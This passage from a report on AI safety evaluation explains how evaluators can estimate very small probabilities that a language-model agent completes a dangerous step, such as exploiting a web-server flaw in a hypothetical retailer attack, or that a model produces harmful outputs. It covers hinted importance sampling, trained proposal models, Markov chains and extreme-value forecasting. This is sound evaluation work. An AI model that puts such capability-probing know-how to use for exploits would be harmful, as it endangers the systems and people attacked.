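Yang and colleagues use the term "under-coverage" for a proposal that gives some successful texts too little probability compared with their unaided share. The third command is a mild case, and the forgotten backup file in the retailer attack would be a severe one. Without a hint, the system has a one in a billion chance of exploiting the flaw in the web server and a one in 10,000 chance of finding the file. A hint about the flaw sends the system straight to it. If hinted attempts find the backup file only once in ten million, a thousand of them will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about one in a billion, when the true probability is 100,000 times higher.

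Large overestimates are much less likely. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true value, so it can exceed twenty times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ therefore implies with 95% confidence that the step probability is at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the hint missed, but it gives no corresponding upper limit.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves another lower limit, which is less sensitive to rare large weights. Let ρ be the average of log₂(q/p) over successful hinted attempts. Then

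unaided success probability ≥ hinted success probability × 2^(−ρ).

For the three commands, ρ is 27.1 bits and the limit is 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. Omitting the third command from the sample barely changes this, because it accounts for less than 2% of hinted successes. The limit is 1.2 bits below the true value. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hinted successes and the unaided ones. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap when they measured help by assigning values to the answers a model received.

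Evaluators can reduce under-coverage by using several hints. Suppose a second hint gives the third command a probability of 0.3 and the other two 0.01 each. If half the attempts use each hint, the right weight for a text y is p(y) divided by its average probability under the two hints. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses this kind of pooling, which physicists call umbrella sampling. Each command now has an average probability of 0.155, so twenty attempts miss the third only 3% of the time, and reaching a 10% error takes about 170 attempts instead of 2,500.

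The mixture can also include attempts without hints. If they make up half of it, no weight can exceed 2, and the AI will find the backup file about once in 10,000 unhinted attempts. After 30,000 unhinted attempts without a success, evaluators could say with 95% confidence that any route the hints missed has a probability below one in 10,000. To show that the probability is even lower, they need either more unhinted attempts or an argument that no other route exists. That argument is easy to make for the lock because only one code opens it.

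### Long attempts

The examples so far involve a single command, but an agent may write thousands of tokens in one attempt, and the attempt's weight is the product of the probability ratios for each token. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about 2^D samples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the target distribution (here, successful unaided attempts) from the distribution that supplies the samples. With plain sampling, D is the surprisal of success, so the rule gives 1/P samples, as expected.

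Small differences at each token add up. If a hinted agent's choices diverge from those of successful unaided attempts by an average of 0.01 bits per token, D is half a bit for a 50-token text but 30 bits for a 3,000-token attempt, which would require about a billion samples. Evaluators can limit D by keeping the hint in place only for the bottleneck step. Once the hint is removed, the agent's token probabilities are the same as in an unaided attempt with the same preceding text, so each later ratio is exactly 1.

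A system that reasons before it acts may well start by discussing the hint, which it would almost never do if it hadn't been given one. Such an attempt can pass the step and still have a weight close to zero. If 99% of successful hinted attempts refer to the hint, nearly the whole estimate comes from the remaining 1%, and the evaluators need about a hundred times as many samples. Asking the system not to mention the hint might help, but its reasoning could still depend on the hint in less obvious ways.

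### Searching for rare inputs

Tests of importance sampling on language models began with simpler events. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a small model would output a particular token on a random input, when the true probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would produce, on average, less than one success even for the most common targets.

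Wu and Hilton built proposal distributions over inputs in two ways. One method adjusts each position separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. Both beat the methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which they attribute to interactions between tokens mattering more in larger models. They finalized the methods on four types of input before testing them on four others, and the results were similar.

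However, these scores include a correction. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and the scoring rule doesn't work with zeros, so Wu and Hilton fitted a formula that turned each method's raw outputs into positive estimates, using other target tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator with one bottleneck step has no known probabilities to fit such a formula to.

Importance sampling also needs at least one success to weigh. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. Yet treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A hinted proposal has the same weakness, because nobody can write the hint without knowing how to pass the bottleneck step.

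### Training a model to produce the rare event

Yang and colleagues study randomness in the output, which is closer to the case of an agent that might find the right move by chance. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's continuation has some rare property. They propose training a copy of the model until the property is common, then sampling from the copy and weighting each text by its probability under the original model.

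The training has two parts. The first raises a smooth signal related to the event, such as the average log-probability of a target token at each position, so that the copy can improve before it has produced a single success. The second penalizes the copy for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original's, which discourages it from settling on one easy way to produce the event. The method strengthens this penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

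They tested the method on 319 events, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token. For ten such events in 50-token texts, with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples after training to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method took about 37 minutes of computing time per event, while plain sampling took more than 24 days, about 950 times as long. In this range of probabilities, the average gain on GPT-2 Small was more than 800-fold at every reported length and level of accuracy.

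With 128 samples, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. Estimates this rough couldn't distinguish 2% from 3%, but they would easily distinguish 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻¹², which a hint count can't do.

Yang and colleagues measure errors in orders of magnitude because the more usual squared relative error penalizes underestimates too little. An estimate ten times too high scores 81 and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801, but an underestimate can never score more than 1. For one token with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by squared error this token appeared to show the method's greatest improvement over plain sampling.

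The gains were smaller when an event could happen in several ways. Counting the compute used for training, the gain was 35-fold for texts that contained "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, but 11-fold when the words could come in any order, because the copy had to keep every order reasonably likely. For the more common word combinations, training took more compute than it saved.

They also reused a copy trained to produce "connect" to estimate the probability of events that didn't quite match. Its estimates were best for that word alone and got worse when other words also counted as success or when the text had to contain additional words. A hint written for one route has a similar limitation when other routes also lead to success.

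### Moving through texts one edit at a time

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a Markov chain that moves from one text to the next. At each step, the method cuts the current text at a random point, has the original model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. Because the original model writes the endings, its probabilities cancel out of the rule, and evaluators need only the texts, not the token probabilities.

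The experiment estimated how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories would produce a 100-token continuation that is very hard to read. The chains reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than 4.1 million plain samples could show. Some of the least readable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave such text a fairly high probability. But the estimates for the rarest scores were still unsettled, since doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly their full value.

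Yang and colleagues ran the Markov chain method on five of their own events, in which a given token appears in a ten-token text. They gave it 1.38 times the computing time that their own method needs for a full estimate, including training.

| True probability | Trained copy | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
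| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The two methods were about equally accurate on the first two events, but the chains never found the other three. Yang and colleagues note that chains can miss an event and still pass the standard check for whether they have run long enough. They didn't tune the Markov chain method for each event, so it might do somewhat better with tuning. Even then, small edits would rarely lead to a success that has no near misses around it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* acknowledges this, and recommends constructing a smooth score for events that are almost always absent.

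Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They matched plain estimates of the probability of harmful responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

### Forecasting across many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use tests on a small sample of queries to estimate how likely the most dangerous of a large number of queries is to produce a harmful output.

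Jones and colleagues find each tested query's probability p of producing the output and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to up to 1,000 times as many queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

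This doesn't measure a bottleneck step, because the line describes how the probability varies from one query to another. An evaluator with one fixed task wants the probability for that task, and results from 90,000 other queries don't determine it. The method also takes each tested query's probability as an input, but for a bottleneck step that probability is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

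The forecasts could still be useful when many people will describe the same task in different words. Some descriptions may include part of the missing idea by accident, and those will give the system its best chance. But if none of the tested queries contains the decisive fact, the fitted line doesn't show how much the probability would jump when someone supplies it.

### What the methods require

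The methods differ in what evaluators need to have before they can start.

| Method | What evaluators need | Events in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted proposal | A working hint, token probabilities with and without it, an automatic check of success | None of the tests above used one |
| Wu and Hilton | Known input probabilities, access to the model's scores and gradients | One output token, random inputs |
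| Yang and colleagues | A copy of the model to train, a smooth signal related to success, an automatic check | Words and profanity in 10 to 50 tokens |
| *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* | Many samples from the model, a smooth score | Readability and likelihood of 100-token texts |
| Jones and colleagues | Many similar queries, the probability for each | Harmful outputs across queries |

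Using the hinted model as the proposal requires less access than training a copy for that purpose, but an outside evaluator may still have to ask the developer for the token probabilities.

The automatic check has to be extremely reliable. Suppose it wrongly accepts a failed command that the system writes once in a thousand attempts, with or without the hint. That command has a weight of 1, so one false success in a thousand samples would give an estimate of 10⁻³ for a step whose true probability is 10⁻⁸. Evaluators should therefore check the successes with the largest weights by hand, since those contribute most to the estimate.

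None of these tests involved an agent that had to find a missing idea during a long task. The events were mostly words, scores or single responses, and for the rarest ones the researchers either knew which token to look for or had a score to guide them. An agent could arrive at the idea behind an exploit at many points in its reasoning and express it in many ways. The proposal distribution therefore has to cover more possibilities, and the importance weights can vary more because they build up over more tokens.

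Evaluators could first test a hinted proposal on an easier agent task. If the bottleneck step in that task has a success probability of about one in a thousand, 100,000 unaided attempts from just before the step would measure that probability to within 10%, and evaluators could compare the result with the estimate from hinted attempts. They could also write several different hints for the same step. If the estimates differed by much more than their standard errors, at least one hint would miss a way to complete the step. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because hints written by people who know the same solution may all miss the same alternative.
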